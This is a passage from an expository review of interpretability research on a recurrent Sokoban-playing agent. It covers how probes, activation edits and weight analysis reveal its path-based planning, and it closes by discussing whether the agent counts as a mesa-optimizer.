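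Some of the DRC's behaviour doesn't fit well with the view that it runs a conventional search. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, but the number of thinking steps was only weakly related to the number of positions A* had to examine. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that the network uses different heuristics from their A* solver, so the weak relationship is evidence against a search like A*, but not against search in general. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a simple level on which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. An agent that reliably checked the result of its plan would not do this, though one that checked badly might.

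The DRC's lead over the ResNet on harder levels also isn't evidence of a special ability to plan, because the DRC was better at all difficulties and had no extra advantage on levels that seem to call for foresight. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared copies of both networks from different stages of training, those that did equally well on unfiltered levels also did about equally well on medium and hard ones.

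I think the behavioural evidence establishes that the network

 

carries out useful computation over several steps, and that some of its mistakes come from acting before this computation has finished. To find out what it computes, researchers had to look inside, first with linear probes, as Bush and colleagues did, and then at the weights themselves, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did.

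### The released agent

FAR AI made that work easier by publishing the trained networks, the training code and the optimal solutions from A*. The download page, *Trained learned planners* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), offers the DRC(3,3), a DRC(1,1) and the ResNet. It also has probes and sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks meant to split activations into interpretable features. The DRC(1,1) is useful for comparison because it has only one layer and one tick per move, yet still paces and improves with thinking steps. The ResNet, which has no memory, does neither.

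Garriga-Alonso and colleagues called the DRC(3,3) a "model organism", after species such as the fruit fly that biologists study because they are convenient. They used the term because the network does something interesting in a difficult game and is still small enough to reverse-engineer. According to the figures in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, it has about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often study.

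The released DRC(3,3) is a single network, so a mechanism found in it could be missing from another network trained in the same way. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained five networks of each architecture from different seeds and chose one for the paper. Their training was much less stable than that of Guez and colleagues, with large differences between seeds and large swings over time.

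## Reading and changing the Sokoban agent's plans

If the Sokoban agent plans its pushes, its network should contain information about a push well before the agent makes it. Bush and colleagues used linear probes to look for this information, then changed the information to see whether the agent would act differently. They trained their own DRC(3,3), which differs from the one FAR AI released. It receives an 8 by 8 grid of symbols without the outer wall, whereas FAR AI's agent receives a 10 by 10 image. It can also stand still, loses 0.01 reward per step instead of 0.1, and trained for 250 million steps, about an eighth as many as FAR AI's agent. It solves 97.3% of new unfiltered levels.

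### Two labels for every square

A DRC has a memory at every square of the board, so Bush and colleagues expected it to store a plan as a map rather than as a list of moves. They defined two concepts, each of which labels every square with one of four directions or "never". Agent Approach Direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. "Never" means that the agent will not step onto the square, or will not push a box off it, in the rest of the episode.

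The small four by four level from the introduction to Sokoban shows how the labels work. The player starts at d2, box 1 is just below at d3, box 2 is at b4, and the targets are at d1 and d4. Suppose the agent plays a 13-move solution. It walks through c2, c3 and c4 to d4, pushes box 1 up twice, walks through c2, b2, a2 and a3 to a4, and pushes box 2 right twice. At the start, the labels are:

| | a | b | c | d |
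|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | never | never | never | never |
| **2** | from right | from right | from right | from below; box up |
| **3** | from above | never | from above | from below; box up |
| **4** | from above | from left; box right | from above; box right | from left |

Box Push Direction is "never" wherever the table gives no direction for a box. The labels change as the agent moves. For example, once the agent has passed through c4 on its way to d4, the approach label at c4 becomes "from left", because the agent will next enter that square while pushing box 2.

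The labels describe what the agent actually does, even when it makes a mistake. If the agent made the losing first push instead, the box label at d3 would be "down". A probe that outputs "up" or "down" for d3 before the first move therefore shows whether the agent is about to make that mistake.

### What the probes could read

Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each concept at each of the three layers, using the cell state (the layer's memory) after the last tick of each step. A 1x1 probe receives only the 32 activations at the square it labels. With five possible labels, it has 160 weights. A 3x3 probe also receives the activations at the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on data from 1,000 episodes on different levels. Baseline probes received the raw observation at the same squares.

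Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used macro F1. The F1 score for one label is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's uses of the label that are correct and R is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels, so always answering "never" scores at most 0.2. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues list for each label gives:

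| Input to the probe | Agent, 1x1 | Agent, 3x3 | Box, 1x1 | Box, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The 1x1 baseline is easy to beat, since knowing that a square contains a box barely helps predict which way the box will go. The baseline still rules out the possibility that the probes work out the route by themselves. Including the neighbouring squares roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds much less to the other probes' scores. The network therefore seems to store each label mostly at the matching position in its memory.

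The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes on a layer's whole cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1x1 probe, but did only slightly better than their baseline. The network therefore does not seem to store its plan as a list.

### How a plan takes shape

To see how plans develop, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the 1x1 probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose over these ticks for both concepts in all three layers. The score measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later did, so the rise shows the network settling on a course of action. A bad plan would also score well if the agent followed it.

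Bush and colleagues drew the decoded box labels as arrows on hand-made levels and watched the arrows change. Some chains of arrows grew forward from a box towards a target, and others grew backward from a target until they met a box. Several chains could grow during a single tick. They compare this to a parallel bidirectional search, which is efficient when both ends of the route are known and suits Sokoban well because the search can start from the boxes and targets.

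In other examples, the arrows first marked a short route that could not work and then changed to a longer one. One box had a direct route down a corridor to a target, but pushing it into the corridor would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows led around the corridor instead. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then changed to lead one of them to a different target that it could also reach.

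Bush and colleagues take these revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, which is the hardest of their three conditions to establish. The evidence is suggestive, but it consists of five selected examples of each pattern rather than a count over many levels. The cause of a revision is also unclear. The network may predict that a route will fail and reject it, or a local rule may erase arrows that lead to a blocked square without comparing any routes.

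Bush and colleagues measured one of these patterns by building 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. In each level, the agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target at the mouth of the corridor. Pushing the box there blocks the way to another box and target at the far end, so the agent has to push the first box aside. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without any thinking steps, but needed three steps to do so with the longest.

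In the examples with long corridors, a chain of arrows grew backward from the far end during the thinking steps. When it reached the mouth of the corridor, the plan for the first box changed. A 14-square corridor took about nine more ticks than a 2-square one, counting the three ticks of the agent's first ordinary step, or a little over one square per tick. This fits a backward search, but also any other process that passes information along a corridor bit by bit, such as filling in dead ends.

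The researchers also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across the planned route, the arrows moved to another route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in only three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching, which would make it more likely to replace a blocked route than to switch to a shorter one.

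The arrows appeared even in levels with no player on the board, where no action could have any effect. In some of these levels the arrows later vanished, which Bush and colleagues could not explain.

### Steering the agent

To test whether the decoded plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added probe vectors (a probe's weights for one label) to the cell state at chosen squares. They used two sets of 200 levels, each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can take a short or a long path to the area with the boxes. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. Without the added vectors, the agent takes the short option in both.

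The edit had two parts. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. The edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used five trained probes and, for comparison, five random ones:

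| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did much better than the random ones in every layer, so the directions the probes found do influence what the agent does. But in Agent-Shortcut levels, the random vectors' success varied widely from probe to probe, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Some random vectors must have redirected the agent quite often, perhaps because disturbing every square of the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it.

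When the researchers edited only the long route, success fell, and it fell much further in Agent-Shortcut levels. They infer that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and plans box routes differently.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent play better, which is more impressive than making it take a detour. They used 200 levels in which the obvious push blocks a corridor. The agent solved none of these without thinking steps and most of them with enough thinking steps. When they added a vector representing a plan for the agent to enter the corridor, or for the box to go another way, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed. Random disruption is unlikely to explain this, because the edited agent avoids a mistake and goes on to finish the puzzle.

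The better edit depended on the layer. In layer 2, marking the agent's path into the corridor was highly successful, while marking the push did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, marking the push worked much better than marking the path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between the two kinds of plan in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. That would be a form of evaluation, but success rates alone don't establish how the network does it.

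### Plans and thinking time during training

The researchers also compared copies of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy, because the correct labels depend on how that copy plays. They gave each copy five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. Thinking steps let a copy solve more additional levels when the probes could read the two concepts better, and when its decoded plans improved more over the 15 ticks.

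This links the plans to the behaviour that first suggested planning, but it is weaker evidence than the edits. All the copies come from one training run, and many abilities improve together early in training. Two such abilities would probably be correlated even if neither depended on the other.

### Predicting pushes 50 steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on FAR AI's agent, but used hard levels, where greedy play fails. Their probe for box directions reads 192 activations at a square, from all three layers. It reached an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe for the agent's own directions reached an F1 score of 72.3%.

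They also changed the way of editing. Bush and colleagues add the same vector whatever the network already represents. Taufeeque and colleagues instead make the smallest change that raises the probe's score for a label to a chosen level α. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights for the label, the edited activations are

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

If the score h·p is already at least α, nothing changes. The researchers also set the scores for the other labels to zero. They report needing this method to affect behaviour on hard levels.

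Across 24,000 test cases, editing the box direction changed the push as intended 49.3% of the time. Many failures occurred when the new direction would have left a box stuck. The researchers therefore also checked whether at least one of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious deadlock, and one did in 82.5% of cases. That figure is less informative than it looks, because three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success in 87% of cases.

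Taufeeque and colleagues' edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, compared with 90% or more for Bush and colleagues' edits. The experiments differ too much for these results to contradict each other. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route, at every step, in levels where both options lead to a solution, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in levels where most alternatives are bad. Taufeeque and colleagues also labelled each square with the direction in which the agent next leaves it, which Bush and colleagues found somewhat harder to decode than the direction of approach. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later gave another reason for weak effects, which is that probes also use channels that have no causal role.

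Taufeeque and colleagues criticise Bush and colleagues' study for relying on simple hand-made levels. This is fair for the edits, but the probes were tested on ordinary Boxoban levels. Together, the two studies show that an edit can redirect a whole plan on hand-made levels and that box plans still matter on hard ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

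The groups disagree more about search. Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans change, as Bush and colleagues did, but found no sign that the network holds several complete plans at once and picks the best. A probe for the value of each plan also failed, though this is weak evidence that the network has no such values. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "search". Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the term for choosing the highest-valued of several plans, while Bush and colleagues accept revising a plan that would fail.

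The probes also helped explain why the agent paces. At the start of a cycle, the F1 score of the box plan was 51%, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside them. The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves while it paces. The faster improvement may partly reflect the lower starting point, which leaves more to correct.

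### Larger boards

FAR AI's network accepts only 10 by 10 boards because the units that choose the action take a fixed number of inputs. The convolutional layers can process other sizes. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the action-choosing units with probes that read the next action at every square, and combined the probes' outputs to choose one action. They fitted this combination on 3,000 levels but did not retrain the convolutional layers.

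The altered network solved 64 of 484 levels (13%) with both sides of the board longer than 10 squares, and 38 of 203 with only one side longer than 10. It solved 221 of 486 levels of the original size from the same collections. The 13% success rate is low, but some of the solved levels had three to four times the area and number of boxes of any training level. The network evidently learned rules for extending routes that work on boards of other sizes.

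With those rules, the network solved every board up to 15 by 15 in levels with one long zigzag route, but it failed on all larger ones, however many thinking steps it had.

### Is recurrence necessary?

The DRC's grid-shaped memory fits Sokoban so well that the plans might be a product of the architecture. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated their study on a feedforward network, a 24-block ResNet that they trained on Sokoban for 250 million steps.

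The same two concepts were readable at individual squares, and the plan developed from block to block instead of from tick to tick. The 1x1 probes improved until about block 10 for box pushes and about block 16 for the agent's movements, then got worse. The network may first compute where the boxes should go and then how the agent has to move. In four levels that the researchers drew, the arrows formed a successful plan by block 10 in two, and changed in ways that resembled the DRC's revisions.

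Edits also steered the ResNet, although Bush and colleagues had to make the vectors four times as strong. The edits worked very well in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. The researchers think the network forms a rough plan there and refines it in later blocks, which would make the early plan easy to change. FAR AI's group also found plan representations with causal effects in a different ResNet, so an agent does not need recurrence to represent plans in Sokoban.

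The ResNet may be able to plan because of its depth. Each of its 24 blocks contains two convolutions, so it has 48 in sequence, while a DRC(3,3) runs nine layers per step. A feedforward network this deep has room to extend a route many times, but it can't compute for longer before acting on a difficult level than on an easy one. A benefit from thinking steps is therefore a poor general test for plans, because this network has plans but cannot show the benefit.

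Two other DRC networks, both trained for 100 million steps, support this. A DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs them once per step, solved 5.3% more medium levels when given five thinking steps. A DRC(1,9), which has one layer and runs it nine times per step, solved only 0.8% more. Both networks represented the two concepts, and editing those representations steered both. In the DRC(9,1), box edits worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8, so a plan can be easy to read in a layer where it is no longer easy to change.

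### Does it have to be Sokoban?

Bush and colleagues also varied the game by training a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan. The agent eats food in a 13 by 13 maze while ghosts chase it, and a power pill lets it eat the ghosts for the next 20 turns. The probe for Agent Approach Direction, which had worked well in Sokoban, detected little in this agent.

A 1x1 probe could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Predicting the direction as well required a 3x3 probe, so the network may either store only the squares or spread the directions over neighbouring positions. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed as the agent played.

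The shorter horizon makes sense in this game because ghosts move by themselves and can make a long route useless, whereas Sokoban's walls never move and its boxes move only when the agent pushes them. An agent that constantly revises its path has little reason to represent the rest of the episode.

But the evidence is much weaker than in Sokoban. The F1 scores were relatively low, and Bush and colleagues chose the 16-step concept only after their original concept failed. They did not edit the network, so nobody knows whether the decoded paths influence the agent. The results show that the network contains information about the agent's near future, which satisfies at most the first of the three conditions for planning.

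The ResNet experiment changes only the network, and the Mini PacMan experiment changes only the game. Bush and colleagues did not test a general-purpose network in a game less suited to maps of future moves, and they leave open whether such an agent would learn to plan.

In *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs that the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero uses information about later moves. Bush and colleagues see this study as an exception, since most earlier studies tested only whether a network represents particular concepts, but they note that it did not examine a wider ability to plan. Look-ahead does not establish planning in their sense, because a network could use information about a later move without forming and evaluating whole plans.

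### AI agents repeat the study

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) reports how well AI agents could rediscover the results of Bush and colleagues. Six language-model agents worked in Station, an environment where agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. They received the research question, the Sokoban environment and a trained network, but had no internet access.

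Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 parts before the runs began. Station recovered an average of 8.33 parts (75.8%) over three runs. It found 99.1% of the probing results, 63.9% of those about how plans form and 60.5% about interventions. Four simpler set-ups with the same research question and at least as much time for experiments recovered only 6.1% to 19.2%, often because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe early on.

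Station's agents did not find the bidirectional search, perhaps because they generally struggled to build on their probing results. But the claim that this search exists is also among those that rely most on people looking at selected examples, so the agents' failure to find it is a mild reason for caution. The high score for probing, by contrast, suggests that other researchers with the same network would find those results fairly easily.

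The scores depend partly on copying the original method. For example, one of the 11 parts requires an intervention in levels with a short and a long solution, so a different but equally good causal test would not count. A language model graded the reports, though one of the original paper's authors, without knowing which system had written each report, agreed with it on 64 of 66 judgments. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent replication.

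The agents may also have learned the answers from their training data. Bush and colleagues' paper came out in April 2025, and the language models' training data end at various dates between January 2025 and January 2026. Du and Chung say they cannot rule this out, but they argue that it does not explain the result. Direct prompting and the simpler set-ups failed to recover most of the findings, and a finding counted only if the agents supported it with experiments.

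The comparison with the simpler set-ups is the better argument that the agents were not remembering the paper. Those set-ups used the same language models but probed for the wrong concepts, and a model that remembered the paper should have known the right ones. The requirement for experiments shows only that the agents tested an idea, not that they came up with it. Du and Chung also point out that Station made discoveries matching work published after the models' training data ended, but those were on other topics and cannot show whether the agents remembered this paper.

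## The planning algorithm in the Sokoban agent's weights

Probing shows that the Sokoban agent's network contains plans, and editing shows that the plans affect its moves, but neither method shows how the network makes a plan. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied the weights of FAR AI's released DRC(3,3). They found several parts of a planning algorithm and concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The evidence for the algorithm is good but incomplete. The conclusion about mesa-optimization is harder to accept because it depends on what counts as an objective inside a network.

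### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, so its hidden state consists of 96 grids with one number per square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many of these grids are maps of future moves, which they call path channels. In a "box right" channel, a high activation at a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right. Individual channels thus carry the kind of information that Bush and colleagues had decoded with a probe that combined all the channels of a layer. Some channels use negative values instead of positive ones, and most are shifted by a square or two relative to the board.

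The researchers sorted all 96 channels by hand:

| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | Future moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and in some channels also boxes or the agent |
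| No label | 21 | Nothing clear |

The first three groups add up to 59 path channels.

The network has short-term channels, for moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels, for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. It uses both because a single map per direction would not be enough if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards. At first, "right" is active in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one. The active "right" blocks the gate through which "down" could enter its own short-term channel. Once the first box has gone, "right" disappears, the gate opens and "down" enters its short-term channel.

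The plan passes from one move to the next mostly through the layers' outputs, h, rather than their memory, c. Replacing c with its average at the start of every move lowered the solve rate by 21%, while doing the same to h lowered it to zero.

### How a path forms

This invented level, a room of four by four squares with walls on all sides, is small enough to trace the algorithm by hand:

| | a | b | c | d |
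|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | player | | | |
| **2** | | box | | |
| **3** | | | wall | wall |
| **4** | | | | target |

The solution is to push the box down twice and then right twice. Pushing it right first is a mistake, because the inner walls block the way down. A correct plan has "down" at b2 and b3, and "right" at b4 and c4.

The first segments of a path come from the picture of the board. The encoder, which turns this picture into features, has no nonlinear step, so the researchers could combine its weights with those of the next layer and see which patterns of coloured pixels activate each path channel. A box activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, and a target activates squares behind it. In the small level, the box starts a "down" segment at b2 and b3 and a "right" segment at b2 and c2. The target starts a "right" segment at c4, because a push to the right from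 there puts the box on the target.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen these segments. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every square. If r(x) is the activation of a "box right" channel at position x in a row, a simplified version of the update is

r′(x) = a × r(x − 1) + b × r(x + 1) + e(x)

The weight a extends a path forwards from a box, and b extends it backwards from a target. e(x) stands for what is on the board near x. The formula leaves out the gates and the other channels. In row 4, the weight b carries "right" from c4 back to b4, while similar weights in the "down" channel carry "down" from b2 along column b.

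Other kernels make turns by passing activation between the channels for different directions. A box that the agent pushes down from b3 lands on b4, so "down" at b3 can activate "right" at b4, and "right" at b4 can activate "down" at b3, which joins the two segments at b4. The weights for turns are smaller than those for going straight, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it.

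Paths stop at walls and targets because the picture and the entity channels contribute negative values there. These values can also spread back along a path. For example, the "right" path from the box runs into the outer wall after d2, and the negative value at the wall passes back through b to d2, c2 and b2, weakening the path. The same kernels that lengthen a path also erase it when the value at its end is negative. The gate o helps make this possible. It lies between −1 and 1 in this network, instead of between 0 and 1 as in a standard LSTM, so it can turn a positive activation into a negative one.

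At b2, "down" now competes with what is left of "right". The short-term channels for different directions have negative weights between them, so a strong activation in one suppresses the others at the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. "Down" wins because its path is stronger. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so the network can keep plans for later.

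The network still has to turn the box's path into moves for the player. To push the box down from b2, the player must move down from b1, so the agent-movement channels copy the box's path shifted by one square. These channels have their own extension kernels, which connect b1 to the player at a1. Four of the next-action channels pick out the move at the player's square, here "right". Another four spread that move over the whole board, where the output units read it. After the player has moved, filters that detect the player's new position erase the completed step from the plan.

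In the real network, all of these processes run at the same time on every part of the board.

### Do the path channels hold the plan?

To find out which channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers erased the memory of selected channels. They replaced the channels' activations with those the network computes from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty hidden state. On medium levels, erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also tested a random subset of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

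The path channels evidently hold most of the memory that matters on these levels. But the other 37 channels include the next-action and entity channels, which the network can largely recompute from the current plan and picture. The network could therefore need such a channel for every move and still do well in this test.

A second test checked the labels. Across 10,000 moves, the researchers edited channels according to their labels to make the agent do something else, and counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the alternative actions. They compared the results with those of the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained on the same agent in 2024:

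| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, player's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Along the probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Along the probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The top scores, which are nearly perfect, are the least interesting because those channels feed the output directly. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included pushes in the scoring.

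Taufeeque and colleagues criticise probes for relying on channels that predict the agent's moves without causing them. Probes are trained only to predict well, so they give weight to any channel that correlates with the right answer, and editing along those weights partly changes channels that don't influence the moves. The results for agent moves fit this criticism well. But for box moves, the channels beat the probe by less than four percentage points, and each figure has a margin of error of more than two, so the probe seems to have found nearly the same thing.

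### Testing the algorithm

Bush and colleagues had inferred from selected examples that plans grow from both ends. The weights of FAR AI's network are better evidence of this, because they contain kernels for both directions of growth.

The researchers tested pruning on a 20 by 20 level. A path grew backward from the target, went straight at a junction, and ended at a wall after one more turn. Negative activation then spread back towards the junction, and the path took the other branch and met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the path continued through the wall.

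They then repeated this edit on moves from 512 levels, choosing cases in which the activation at a planned square fell by more than half in one step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers point out that negative values in short-term channels also come from the winner-takes-all mechanism and from heuristics for avoiding deadlocks. That could explain the lower figure, but they did not separate these cases to check.

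The researchers tested the winner-takes-all mechanism causally on a single constructed level with two equally good routes. One route was slightly stronger by chance and suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

The most persuasive test improved the agent's performance on large levels. The original network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 and on the pruning level when it is enlarged to 30 by 30. It fails because a path's activation in the channels fades as the path grows, and after 10 to 15 squares too little is left to extend it. The researchers therefore multiplied by 1.2 the kernels that update the hidden state, without retraining. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and the pruning level up to 40 by 40.

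A factor of 1.4 was too large. On the 40 by 40 level, the path got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. A hypothetical example shows why the range is so narrow. If a path keeps 80% of its strength from one square to the next, it has about 4% left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves about 54%. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows with every square until it reaches the network's upper limit. Negative values may then no longer be able to erase a bad path.

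This success supports the account of how paths grow, but the edit changed more than the path channels. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so other channels probably contribute to the effect.

#### Other networks and earlier stages of training

To see whether other seeds lead to the same mechanisms, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, labeling their channels automatically. They found 28 to 36 movement channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels. The winner-takes-all pattern appeared in most of the networks, though evidently less clearly in some. The automatic labels are somewhat rough (on the original network, they matched the manual box and agent labels with an F1 score of 73.7%), and the comparison covers channels and weights, not the effects of editing them.

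The researchers also traced the winner-takes-all mechanism through training. If s is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and c is the average weight to the channels for other directions, their measure is

W = (s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

W rose from −1 to +1 within the first 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. This was well before 70 million steps, when thinking steps were already a strong benefit. The researchers describe the rise as a rapid phase transition, but W exaggerates how sudden it was, because it equals +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, even if both are tiny. The weights kept growing long afterwards.

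### What is still unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and one reason is that 21 channels remain unlabelled. They describe these channels as not very useful, but also report that unlabelled channels, which they call "heuristics", are sometimes important, apparently on harder levels. The unlabelled channels may contain plans too. A regression on current positions and future moves predicted their activations with a correlation of 40%, compared with 16% for current positions alone.

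The researchers are confident that such channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term channels predict the next action almost perfectly. But a channel can predict an action very well without being the only influence on it, and the researchers themselves criticise this kind of evidence when it comes from probes.

The clear pattern of forward and backward extension appears when the researchers average over many kernels, but most of the individual kernels that connect "box down" channels do not show it.

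The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but the researchers can't explain how the agent decides when to switch. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

The largest gap in the explanation probably concerns how boxes affect each other. Researchers have best explained how the agent finds a route for one box, which is the easy part of Sokoban. In the earlier example, where one greedy push can lose the level, a box has one target directly below it and another target two squares above it. The mechanisms described so far would favour the losing push, because the path to the lower target is straight and shorter. The agent often avoids such mistakes when it has time to think, so something else must weaken that path. The heuristics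 against deadlocks may do this, but nobody has worked out how they operate.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

In their 2024 post, Taufeeque and colleagues presented the agent as a mesa-optimizer. One of the team was more careful in the comments, calling it a "really good mesa-optimizer candidate" and adding that it remained to be seen how good. The 2026 paper drops this qualification and presents the network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist.

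The evidence that the agent plans is that its network has the parts a search algorithm needs. The path channels represent plans. The extension kernels act as part of a transition model, a model of how actions change the state, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The strength of a path's activation works somewhat like a value, since obstacles lower it and the network selects the strongest path. The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* call this strength only "sort of a value function".

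The winner-takes-all mechanism appears to contradict Taufeeque and colleagues' tentative 2024 conclusion that the network does not choose the highest-valued of several plans. Both findings could be right, because the mechanism compares directions at one square, usually for one box. The network could do this all over the board without ever holding two complete solutions to a level.

The finding also helps settle whether a change of plan shows that the agent evaluated the plan or only that a local rule erased a blocked path. Much of the pruning in FAR AI's network follows a local rule of this sort, similar to how the maze network in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* seemed to spread negative marks from dead ends. But in the Sokoban agent, alternative paths also compete with each other.

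#### A value that ignores length

No reply to the 2026 claim seems to have been published, but some of the paper's own results count against it. The most telling result comes from a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The researchers wrote both routes into the hidden state at the start, each without its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

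The network therefore seems to select whichever path connects first, and its path channels do not represent length. The training reward does depend on length, because each step subtracts 0.1, so taking the longer route would reduce the reward by at least 0.6. In ordinary play, a short route usually connects first because paths grow at most one square per layer, so the agent behaves as if it preferred short routes.

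Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's behavioural objective, which its behaviour appears to optimize, from its mesa-objective, which it actually uses in its internal search. Any system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective could be to behave like a bottle cap. The agent's preference for short routes is part of its behavioural objective but apparently not part of any mesa-objective.

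Taufeeque and colleagues regard the mismatch with the training reward as benign, and for an agent in a box-pushing game it is. But the mismatch makes it unclear whether the activations are values in the usual sense, since they measure how well a path is connected, not how much reward it will bring. The critic does estimate reward, and the researchers suspect that it counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic's estimate depends on path length but the choice between paths does not, much like the split between critic and policy in CoinRun.

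#### Where is the objective?

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system with both a search and an explicitly represented objective. There is fairly good evidence that the Sokoban agent performs a limited search, but its objective is much harder to locate. The network's paths lead to targets because many filters, in several layers and channels, respond to the colour of a target and start paths there. One could call these filters the objective, but then the objective is part of the machinery that builds plans, and the network has no separate place where another goal could replace it.

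A retargeting experiment could show whether this matters. Researchers could change the filters so that paths start from another kind of square and see whether the agent delivers boxes there as skillfully as usual. Writing a false target into the entity channels would be easier but less informative, because, like the edit that moved the cheese for the Procgen mouse, it might only mislead the agent about where a target is. Taufeeque and colleagues report neither experiment, but say they hope their work will lead to research on identifying a model's goal.

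The dispute would matter less under a looser definition. In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an online post that predates all of this work on the Sokoban agent, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) argue that mesa-optimization is a matter of degree. They expect networks to mix heuristics with pieces of search, as a chess grandmaster does with one second to move, and doubt that researchers will find a separate search module. The Sokoban agent fits this description quite well. It has recognisable pieces of a search algorithm, but the same channels hold the plan and its value, and the same kernels extend and prune paths.

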